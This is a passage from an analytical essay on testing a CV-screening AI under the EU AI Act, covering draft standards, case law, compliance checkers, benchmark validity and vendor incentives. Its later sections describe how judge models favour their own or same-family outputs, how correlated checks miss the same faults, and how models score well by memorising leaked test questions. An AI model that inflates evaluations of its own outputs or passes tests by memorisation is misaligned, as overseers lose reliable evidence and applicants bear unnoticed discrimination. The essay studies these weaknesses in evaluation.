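| Standard | Subject | Related article | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
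| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Supports 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating systems that process language | Supports 15 | In development |

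The standards on bias and on language systems are "supporting" documents. CEN-CENELEC notes that the Commission will not necessarily cite every harmonised standard, and the bias standard may gain legal force indirectly, because the data standard refers to it. Bias is probably the most important subject in the table for a CV screener.

### A compliant process with an inadequate test

Clause 8.4 of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a quality management standard, requires the provider to write test plans that suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and must describe the test conditions so that someone else can reproduce them. The provider chooses the limits, and the draft sets no minimum accuracy, maximum error rate or number of test cases.

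Suppose the staffing firm writes in its test plan that the screener passes if it handles all 200 preset cases without a failure. It names the person responsible, records the software version, runs the suite and files the report. The firm now has a numerical limit, a reproducible procedure and written evidence. However, the 200 cases might include no applicants with career breaks or foreign qualifications. The draft doesn't specify which cases or measurements a CV screener needs.

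An auditor could still object that the test is unsuitable. The draft distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specifications, from validation, which also confirms that those specifications are adequate for the intended purpose. In its example, a laboratory with a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water would have to validate it separately before using it on human blood serum. By the same logic, the staffing firm should not assume that an evaluator designed for chatbots can detect discrimination in a ranking. But the standard gives no figure to compare the results with, so the auditor and the firm might end up arguing about what "adequate" means.

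Under clause 9.2 of the draft, a provider that buys evaluations or testing from outside must also control them through its own quality management system. It must write down its criteria for choosing suppliers, including their reliability and ability to meet its requirements, then monitor their performance and keep records. The draft only recommends that the provider tell suppliers its requirements and acceptance procedures. These obligations all fall on the provider. A vendor can sell a test suite without following EN 18286, although it might publish the records if many customers asked for the same ones.

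People affected by a system have a smaller role. CEN-CENELEC's draft recommends that providers consider consulting them, and its recruitment example describes consulting workers and their representatives about which impacts to investigate as "essential". Job applicants might well have told the staffing firm that they cared more about their scores than about how polite the explanations were. But a provider can satisfy the clause without consulting anyone, because the wording is only "should consider".

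Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) said in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a July webinar by the British standards body BSI, that EN 18286 is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product's conformity. On a slide advertising BSI's own AI testing service, they also claimed that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system would need a third-party assessment. This is wrong, since hiring software normally goes through internal control. National standards bodies can have a commercial interest in the market for tests as well as a role in writing the rules.

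#### Will the other standards set pass marks?

The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, could fill part of the gap. CEN-CENELEC says it provides specific technical methods and that the standard on language systems provides "frameworks and methods" for evaluation. Neither description mentions a minimum score. A single minimum for all systems seems unlikely, because the accuracy standard has to work for border control and credit scoring as well as CV screening.

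If providers do choose their own limits, the Commission will have to decide whether this satisfies its own rule against arbitrary choices. The standard could make the choice less arbitrary without giving a number, by requiring the provider to derive the limit from the harm that an error would cause, calculate the statistical uncertainty, and report results separately for men and women. A provider that picked a convenient limit would then find it harder to claim that it had followed the standard. It is not yet clear whether the final text will be that demanding.

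Until then, a vendor's preset pass mark is a commercial decision that no cited standard supports. The staffing firm can adopt it and use EN 18286 to help document why, but an authority does not have to presume that the pass mark meets Article 15.

### Who writes the standards

The JTC 21 plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 drew around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC attended, as did the consumer body ANEC, Small Business Standards (SBS) and several non-profit groups. Some of these organisations have real influence over the drafting. SBS leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness.

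Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the process. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It argued that the public should know who is drafting rules that affect fundamental rights.

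The Commission replied that the work requires "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure or find out whether an "independent" consultant also works for a cloud company. A headcount is also weak evidence of who has the time to write the text. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standardisation work, of which AI is only a part.

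The argument from expertise is convincing for some decisions, because engineers at AI companies are likely to know how a judge model fails or how test questions leak into training data. But they have no special authority on how many qualified women a CV screener may wrongly reject, which is a question about fairness and acceptable harm. If the committee leaves that number to providers, it gives the decision to companies with a financial interest in a lenient answer. A company that sells test suites would have a more specific conflict of interest if it helped write the standard for tests, which it could do without the public having an official list on which to look it up.

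The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency. She assessed the Commission's conduct and did not certify that any particular standard was good enough.

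### What the EU courts have decided

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier of stone aggregate after floors cracked in a youth centre. The aggregate was meant to comply with a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice how far the standard mattered in a sales dispute. The Court ruled that it can interpret a cited harmonised standard because the standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. But the standard's test methods did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the aggregate matched the contract, and the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the aggregate was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law.

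The ruling gives the Commission a more active role than publishing standards. The Court said the Commission closely monitors the work on standards, and gave this oversight as a reason why they are part of EU law. The Commission now accepts that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text, and that it has final responsibility for quality control. It still maintains that CEN and CENELEC decide the technical content, and that it cannot interfere with that content if the standard meets the legal requirements. If a provider complains about a weak accuracy test, each side could therefore hold the other responsible, since CEN and CENELEC chose the test and the Commission approved it.

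*James Elliott* did not make the Commission or CEN liable for a bad standard. The builder was suing its supplier, and CEN was not a party. Anyone seeking compensation from the Commission would have to show under general EU law that the Commission committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, and that the breach directly caused the loss. This is hard to prove where the Commission has discretion, as it does when judging whether a technical standard is adequate. A claim against CEN or CENELEC would normally depend on national liability law, since the AI Act contains no special right to sue them.

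In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Commission had refused on copyright grounds to give two non-profit organisations copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure and overturned both the refusal and a 2021 judgment that had upheld it (Euronews, 2024). Since the Commission has now cited EN 18286, a rejected job applicant should be able to request the text and see what the staffing firm claims to have followed.

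The applicant might still not find out why the committee chose that text. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anjinho pointed out in a letter of April 2026 that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Someone trying to prove that the committee knew about a flaw in a test would want those documents.

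A dispute over cigarettes shows how a standard can fail because of its test method. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), a Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that the official method for measuring tar and nicotine gave results that were too low. The measuring machine leaves open tiny filter ventilation holes that smokers cover with their fingers and lips. The Court upheld the EU law requiring the method, but ruled that standards could not bind the general public if the EU had not published their text in the Official Journal. The foundation could therefore continue its challenge in the Dutch courts, but the ruling did not give smokers a right to compensation from the standards body.

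### Correcting a weak standard

Under the EU's standardisation regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal would end the presumption that systems meeting the standard comply with the legal requirements it covers. Article 81 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to use this procedure if it agrees with a national authority that a system broke the rules because of a defective standard.

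Job applicants, vendors and providers can't make a formal objection, though they can lobby a government to make one. The procedure also doesn't compensate anyone. It is most useful against a standard that contains a specific requirement that is wrong, such as a minimum sample size that is too small. A government would find it harder to object to a standard that requires each provider to choose a suitable sample.

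The Commission can also write "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. Article 41 allows this in several situations, including when standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Common specifications bind providers more tightly than standards do, because a provider that departs from them must justify its solution as at least equivalent. They would also simplify accountability, since the Commission could not attribute the technical content to CEN and CENELEC.

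In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act. It preferred to support JTC 21, perhaps with guidance to cover gaps, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from National Board of Trade Sweden, warns of unresolved copyright problems and of fragmentation if the EU expands the use of such specifications before it reforms the wider system.

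On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation, which would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let other organisations contribute. The Commission wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years would still be a long time for a standard on testing language models. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the revision. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which supports open-source software and welcomed the proposal. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

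### Negligent standard-setters in the United States

American courts have dealt more directly with whether a standards body must compensate injured people. They have reached conflicting decisions, even in cases against the same body.

William Snyder contracted HIV from a blood product during heart surgery in 1984, before a direct test for the virus was available. The American Association of Blood Banks, whose standards most blood banks followed, had not recommended an indirect test that would have identified many high-risk donors. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that the association was 30% at fault. The court stressed the association's great influence over blood banks and regulators, and the foreseeable danger to patients. In *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), a California appeals court considered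 another transfusion from 1984 and held that the association owed the patient no duty of care. Experts had disagreed at the time about the value of indirect testing, and the California judges were reluctant to let juries punish an association for its position in a scientific debate.

*Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000) involved a teenager who was paralysed after diving into a home swimming pool. A trade association had published a standard for which diving boards were safe with which pools. A Washington appeals court upheld the association's liability, reasoning that it had voluntarily taken on the task of setting safety standards and that manufacturers relied on it. The association also knew of research showing a danger to some divers, but did not change the standard. An Illinois appeals court reached the opposite result in *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber* (1999), after roof trusses collapsed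 on construction workers. A trade institute had published recommendations on bracing trusses, and the court held that it owed the workers no duty, in part because it had no control over how builders used them.

These cases don't bind European courts, but they suggest what an injured person would have to argue. CEN and CENELEC have at least as much influence as the blood bank association, since citation gives their standards official legal effect. But they don't inspect providers or require them to use a particular test, and that would help them in a court that followed *Bailey*. A claim would be strongest if JTC 21 had recommended a specific test after learning that it missed a serious form of discrimination.

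It would be difficult to sue over EN 18286. The blood bank association had failed to recommend a specific test, and the pool association had approved specific dimensions. If the published EN 18286 follows its draft, the staffing firm chose both the test and the pass mark, and CEN and CENELEC could reply that their standard required the firm to choose suitable ones.

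## How well do ready-made tests measure what the law requires?

Ready-made tests are good at showing whether a system's behavior has changed, but they are much weaker evidence that it complies with the AI Act. A passing result can mislead for four reasons. The test may measure the wrong thing, as when an evaluator for hateful language is used to test for discrimination. It may include too few cases, or cases unlike those the system will encounter in use. The scoring may be unreliable. The test may also have been adequate when the company ran it but no longer match the system its customers use.

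*ComplianceAtlas* (2026) presents software for finding gaps in AI Act compliance. Its checklist of similar faults includes metrics that don't suit the type of system, testing only in laboratory conditions, a lack of monitoring after launch, and purely relative pass marks such as "better than baseline". A bad CV screener could meet such a pass mark if its predecessor was worse.

### What compliance checkers check

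*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 publicly available tools chosen from an initial 45. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots and two analyse technical material. The researchers wrote six scenarios, one of them about the provider of a CV-screening system, and answered all eight questionnaires for each scenario, which produced 48 reports. They left the other four tools out of this part because their outputs were not comparable.

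They also recorded which articles of the AI Act each of the 12 tools covered. Ten covered Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Just one of the eight questionnaires covered any of these seven articles, and none covered Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The staffing firm could learn from a typical questionnaire that its screener is high-risk, but not how to test it.

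Tao and colleagues suggest that tools stop at this point because the later articles call for evidence about datasets, logs and evaluations that a few questions cannot provide. Some of the tools are presented only as a way to classify a system's risk, so leaving out the later articles is not always a defect. A more general weakness is that none of the 12 explicitly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word or phrase that signalled doubt or a condition. The researchers advise companies to use the tools for initial orientation, "not as evidence of compliance".

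Because most of these tools are questionnaires, the study is only indirect evidence about technical tests. It also counts an article as covered even if the tool addresses it only superficially. For example, it counts COMPL-AI, the open-source suite, as covering Article 14 on human oversight. COMPL-AI cites that article for the requirement that people can interpret a system's output, and it measures this partly by whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy on trivia questions. The staffing firm could not learn from that result whether a recruiter can recognise a bad ranking.

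### How COMPL-AI turns law into scores

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, describe how they built the suite:

1. They took six ethical principles from a recital to the AI Act, such as transparency and non-discrimination.
2. They gathered the Act's requirements under each principle and restated them as 18 technical requirements for language models.
3. Where they could, they attached published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method.
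4. They converted each benchmark result to a score between 0 and 1.
5. They averaged the scores for each requirement, then for each principle, and finally for the model as a whole.

The table shows some of these translations, with the range of scores for the 12 language models they tested in 2024.

| Technical requirement | What the benchmarks measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether answers hold up when questions contain spelling errors, dialect or other changes | 0.53–0.90 |
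| Absence of bias | Whether the model produces prejudiced answers or text about particular groups | 0.65–0.86 |
| Fairness | Whether guesses about a person's income depend on sex, and whether recommendations change with protected characteristics | 0.37–0.63 |
| Harmful content | Whether the model produces toxic text | 0.96–0.99 |
| User privacy | Whether the model has memorised particular personal details | 1 for every model |
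| Explainability | No benchmark available | None |

All 12 models did very well on harmful content, but none scored above 0.63 on fairness. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that a model can write inoffensive text and still treat people differently because of their sex. This is another reason to doubt Credo AI's use of a hateful-content evaluator for fairness testing.

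The averaging is open to dispute because a provider of a high-risk system must meet all the requirements that apply to it, and good privacy does not make up for discrimination. Guldimann and colleagues chose a simple average because the Act does not rank its requirements. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.84 overall, including a perfect 1.00 for privacy and data governance. The researchers call the benchmarks behind the privacy score largely ineffective, since they check for particular books and personal details without access to the model's real training data. Leaving out privacy and data governance would lower the model's average to 0.80.

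COMPL-AI would also miss errors that come from the screener's instructions, scoring formula or text extraction, because it tests only the language model. Buscemi and colleagues object to fixed suites in general, arguing that nobody can prescribe metrics, thresholds and test methods in advance because systems differ in sector and risks. Their argument is convincing for a CV screener, whose errors depend on the jobs and applicants involved. A fixed suite is easier to defend for comparing language models before choosing one.

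A European Commission spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements", according to Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI*. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for reading such results, notes that only 12 of the 18 requirements are connected to public benchmarks. Guldimann and colleagues say they cannot convert their scores into verdicts on compliance until concrete standards exist.

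*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) summarises critics' arguments that compliance with the Act may be impossible to measure, partly because researchers have no agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias. This seems too pessimistic about the CV screener, because the staffing firm can compare the screener's scores for the paired CVs described earlier. It is harder to determine how large a difference in scores, or how many errors of other kinds, the law tolerates. Neither the Act nor a cited standard gives a number, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) treats the choice of metric and threshold as partly a value judgement. For example, a strict threshold might reject more of the qualified applicants, while a lenient one gives recruiters more unsuitable candidates to review.

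Legal experts may not agree on a pass mark either. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models assess compliance with the AI Act by comparing their assessments with human ones. Because human assessments are subjective, three people independently scored each excerpt from a compliance file, and most of the analysis used the middle score.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Researchers use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A driving test has low construct validity if candidates can pass by memorising the route. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found that:

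- 53.4% of the articles introducing the benchmarks gave evidence of construct validity;
- among those that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition;
- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The reviewers made judgement calls, and agreement was only moderate when two of them assessed the same article. They also looked at academic benchmarks rather than commercial test suites. A vendor may have done better work on its own evaluators, but a customer has no reason to assume so without seeing it. A commercial suite built from academic benchmarks, as COMPL-AI is, inherits their weaknesses.

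Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, which draws on about 100 studies. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, but their paper does not represent the Commission's official position. One study they describe found that four fairness benchmarks for language software all left concepts such as "stereotype" poorly defined, so a company could pass such a test without knowing what kind of unfairness it had ruled out.

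Another of their examples shows how a system can get the right answers for the wrong reason. An AI model seemed very accurate at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive images also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to look for the tube. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A CV screener could similarly do well on preset cases by favouring neat formatting, if all the strong candidates in them had neatly formatted CVs.

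Eriksson and colleagues chose studies that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, so their review can't show how common each problem is. Bean and colleagues' study is better evidence of this because they selected benchmarks without first looking for faults. Together, the two papers give a provider good reason to ask for validity evidence before relying on a score.

### What do 200 passes prove?

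Suppose the staffing firm's test does measure the right thing, and the 200 CVs are a random sample of those the screener will receive. The earlier calculation, which found that 200 cases were too few for a 1% limit, can also be used to find the limit they do support. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. With no failures, the firm can therefore rule out rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

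If the screener handles 20,000 applicants, a 1.5% failure rate means errors for 300 people. The test cannot rule out that many errors at the chosen level of confidence, but 300 is not a prediction, and the true number might be zero.

The result is weaker for small groups. If 5% of applicants have a career break, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of them. Even if the screener handles all ten correctly, its failure rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 26%. Among 20,000 applicants, about 1,000 would have a career break, and the screener could mishandle about 260 of them without the firm having good evidence of a problem.

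Discrimination is even harder to find by counting failures, because each score may look reasonable on its own. If the screener shortlists 50% of qualified men and 40% of equally qualified women, the firm would need almost 400 qualified applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. It would need fewer CVs if it used matched pairs that differed only in the applicant's sex, because differences in experience and qualifications would not obscure the gap.

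All of these calculations, including the 1.5% limit, assume random sampling, but the platform wrote or selected its 200 preset cases rather than drawing them at random from any firm's applicants. If the cases are unusually difficult, the screener's real failure rate could be lower than the calculation suggests. If they leave out common situations, it could be far higher, and running more cases of the same kind would not help.

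Academic benchmarks often have this problem too. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of those they reviewed, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. They give the example of mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues also point out that a small, well-designed set of questions can be more informative than a large one. Two hundred cases could be enough for some purposes if the firm had chosen them to represent its customers' jobs and applicants.

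A single benchmark can also have a lot of influence. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared the questions in existing benchmarks with categories of risk under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with models' tendency to make things up. Discriminatory bias had the second-most questions overall, but almost all came from one benchmark, BBQ. COMPL-AI also uses BBQ, so several products that seem to be separate tests could all miss a type of discrimination that BBQ leaves out.

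### Can a judge model score reliably?

Even well-chosen cases are of limited use if the scorer misses the failures. If a judge model misses half of the screener's mistakes, zero reported failures in 200 random cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, or 600 of the 20,000 applicants. The firm can estimate the judge's error rate by having recruiters score a sample of the same outputs, though this adds some of the cost that a ready-made test was supposed to avoid.

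Judge models also tend to rate text like their own more highly. A simple comparison can exaggerate this effect, because a good model's own answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with the ranking given by a panel of other judges. Every judge in its main experiment ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did.

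In that study, removing the scoring instructions did not weaken the preference. The researchers concluded, with support from earlier work, that rewriting the instructions is not an effective way to control it. Hiding the models' names didn't help either, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges knew which model had written each answer.

Self-preference varies considerably between models. *UDA* (2025) measured values from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, where a negative value means a judge rated its own answers lower than other judges did. A customer therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

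Using a different model from the same company may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured other models from their own "family", including when they scored answers against written criteria. If the staffing firm's screener runs on an OpenAI model and its judge is GPT-4o mini, the judge may score the screener's explanations too generously. The firm could make this worse by using the judge's feedback to improve the explanations. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a model repeatedly revised its own text, which made the text more fluent and also strengthened the model's preference for it.

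In much of this research, judges compare competing answers, but in a compliance test they usually decide whether one answer is acceptable. A judge that favors its own answer enough to rank it second instead of third might still reject a seriously flawed explanation. The bias is most likely to matter in borderline cases, which are the ones worth checking in a test with no reported failures. Vendors could publish how often their judges agree with human experts in a given field, although they may have little commercial reason to.

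### Two checks with the same blind spot

A company might try to compensate for an imperfect test by adding a second one. How much this helps depends on whether the two tests miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the following formula:

P(both miss) = *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ + ρ√[*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)*p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ)]

Here *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the probabilities that each check misses a fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each check misses 10% of faults and the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and 1% of faults escape both checks. If ρ is instead 0.5, the second part of the formula adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, so 5.5% escape both.

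Correlations like this can arise when checks share components. Suppose the language model in the CV screener undervalues foreign degrees, and a judge model from the same family does too. The screener gives an engineer from Nigeria a low score, and the judge rates the screener's explanation as sensible. A second judge from the same family would probably give the same rating.

Adding judges has diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text rather than looking for legal faults, so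 the correlation could be different for compliance tests.

Buying from another vendor reduces the number of shared components but doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a well-known software experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, and two vendors might also build their fairness evaluators from the same public benchmark.

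Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system, and how hard it would be to alter the evidence. The lowest of the three is the overall grade. If the staffing firm's compliance team used a judge with the same model version, tools and hosting as the screener, and relied on the platform's ordinary logs, its audit would get 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, and so 0 overall.

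In a mathematical model of different checking arrangements, an internal team using a checking agent from the same model family and ordinary logs would find and report an estimated 5.9% of the faults that the original system had missed, even among faults that left a record. An outside firm using the same model family and tamper-evident records would catch 8.9% for the hardest types of fault. An internal team with different technology and more secure records would catch 51.6%. Under the model's assumptions, changing the technology helps more than hiring an outsider.

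The two researchers calculated these percentages from values they chose, not from observations of real audits. The 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible values, and the 51.6% falls to 30.6% under a less favourable assumption about the technology. Their general point about shared components is better supported than any of the figures. It also shows a gap in the AI Act, whose rules on notified bodies deal with people and financial interests. A notified body could satisfy these rules while using a judge model from the same family as the system it was assessing.

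Independence also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

### When the system or the test changes

A test report describes the screener only as it was on the day of the test. The staffing firm may later win a customer that hires warehouse workers when the test cases covered only office jobs, or applicants may start writing their CVs with chatbots. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that the Act's requirements call for continuous monitoring rather than reliance on a one-time certificate. Their proposed checks include "drift detection", which means looking for changes in the incoming data and evaluating how the system behaves under them.

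The test itself can change too. Tao and colleagues gave one of the chatbot checkers the same prompt using two different OpenAI models. With GPT-4o, the checker wrongly classified an AI system as prohibited, and with GPT-5 it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. A vendor that replaces its judge model could likewise change a customer's result from pass to fail, or the reverse, even if the customer's product stays the same. A test report is much easier to interpret later if it records the versions of both the judge model and the system tested.

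ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are updating the benchmarks in *COMPL-AI*, partly because some had become too easy or their questions might have been in models' training data. According to the documentation, scores from the first and second versions are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. As of March 2026, the new version's list of benchmarks included none for privacy.

When test questions leak into training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 attempted problems from a programming-contest website. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later. A popular compliance suite could have the same problem if its test cases are public or many customers upload them to AI services.

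Test designers therefore face a trade-off. Reusing the same cases makes results comparable over time but gives models more chances to memorise them. Using new cases prevents memorisation but makes it harder to tell whether a change in scores comes from the system or the test. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI for legal work, cites a proposal for a "living benchmark" that reruns every quarter to keep up with model updates. It also cautions that a benchmark is informative only about work similar to its contents. A quarterly rerun of 200 office-job CVs would still not test the screener on warehouse workers.

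### What ready-made tests do well

Consistency is the main advantage of a ready-made test. *VERA* describes software that fixes how a benchmark runs so that two runs are comparable. Runs are hard to compare when a company improvises its own test and a different employee repeats it six months later. Fixed cases are particularly good for finding regressions, where something that used to work has stopped working. If the screener passed all 200 cases in March and fails 12 after a model update in April, the firm knows that something has changed and which CVs to examine, even if the original 200 passes proved little about real applicants.

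Ready-made tests are also quick and cheap. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers can run benchmarks regularly while they build a system and get frequent feedback. A developer can run the whole COMPL-AI suite with a single command and see the result for each test question. At the earlier estimate of $12 per evaluator for 200 cases, the staffing firm could afford to repeat its test after every update. That would be unrealistic if experienced recruiters had to score every output.

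A standard suite may also reveal problems that a developer wouldn't have thought to test for. In COMPL-AI's results, Qwen1.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored a respectable 0.71 for capabilities but 0.37 for fairness, the lowest fairness score of the 12 models. A staffing firm that chose its language model by general ability alone would have missed the low fairness score.

Failures are often more useful than passes. One confirmed case of the screener rejecting a qualified applicant because of a foreign degree shows that it can make that mistake, however the vendor chose the test cases. Relying on a pass requires much more evidence, including evidence that the cases resemble real applications and that the scorer would have noticed an error.

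## Why might a vendor sell a test that is easy to pass?

A test vendor could fix many of these weaknesses by adding harder cases, checking its judge model against human experts and setting a tougher pass mark, but some of its customers would then fail. The staffing firm is paying for a report it can put in its compliance file, and a failure would delay the launch of its CV screener. If the firm dislikes the result, it can buy from another vendor next year. If the screener rejects qualified women, most of the harm falls on them, and they had no part in choosing the test.

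A vendor with many customers like this can earn more from an easy test than from a strict one. Without setting out to deceive anyone, it might notice that customers who pass renew their subscriptions, and gradually drop the test cases that cause complaints.

### What leniency is worth

Suppose a vendor has 100 customers who each pay €10,000 a year, and a strict test would drive away 40 of them. Leniency is then worth 40 × €10,000, or €400,000 a year. If the contracts cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, the most it could owe its customers is €1 million. Let *p* be the chance that it has to pay the full amount. Leniency is profitable as long as

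*p* × €1,000,000 < €400,000,

so the vendor loses money by it only if *p* is above 40%.

These are invented numbers, and the sum leaves out legal costs, partial payouts and claims from injured people who never signed the contract. A full payout is less far-fetched than it may sound, because all 100 customers use the same suite and one flaw could affect them all. But 40% is still a very high chance for a fault that may never come to light. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions:

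| Assumptions | Gain from leniency | Most the vendor could lose | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts cap liability at fees paid | €400,000 | €1 million | 40% |
| Same cap, but a scandal also costs €2 million in later sales | €400,000 | €3 million | 13% |
| Liability of up to €100,000 per customer | €400,000 | €10 million | 4% |
| Cap at fees paid, but a strict test drives away only 5 customers | €50,000 | €1 million | 5% |

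Even a small risk of a full payout makes a lenient test unprofitable if few customers mind a strict one. Much the same is true for a vendor that faces ten times the liability.

### Certifiers that reveal little

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know their products' quality and buyers do not. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that can discover a product's quality and chooses how much to reveal. In a range of situations, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the value the market creates.

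Suppose, as a simplified example, that products' values are spread evenly from €0 to €100 and that buyers pay the average value of products they can't tell apart. The certifier gives the same seal to every seller that pays. If buyers assume that a product without the seal is worthless, products with it sell for €50, and every seller will pay almost €50 for the seal.

If the certifier instead publishes each product's exact value, owners of poor products no longer want to take part. The most profitable fee is €25, at which only the better half of sellers buy a certificate. (A seller with a €50 product is indifferent, since it would keep €25 after the fee and get €25, the average value of uncertified products, without a certificate.) The certifier earns an average of €12.50 per seller in the market, about a quarter of what it earned by revealing nothing.

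The seal is valuable in this example because buyers assume the worst about anyone without it. Similarly, once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider with no test report will be breaking the law, so it has reason to pay for a report even if the report contains little information.

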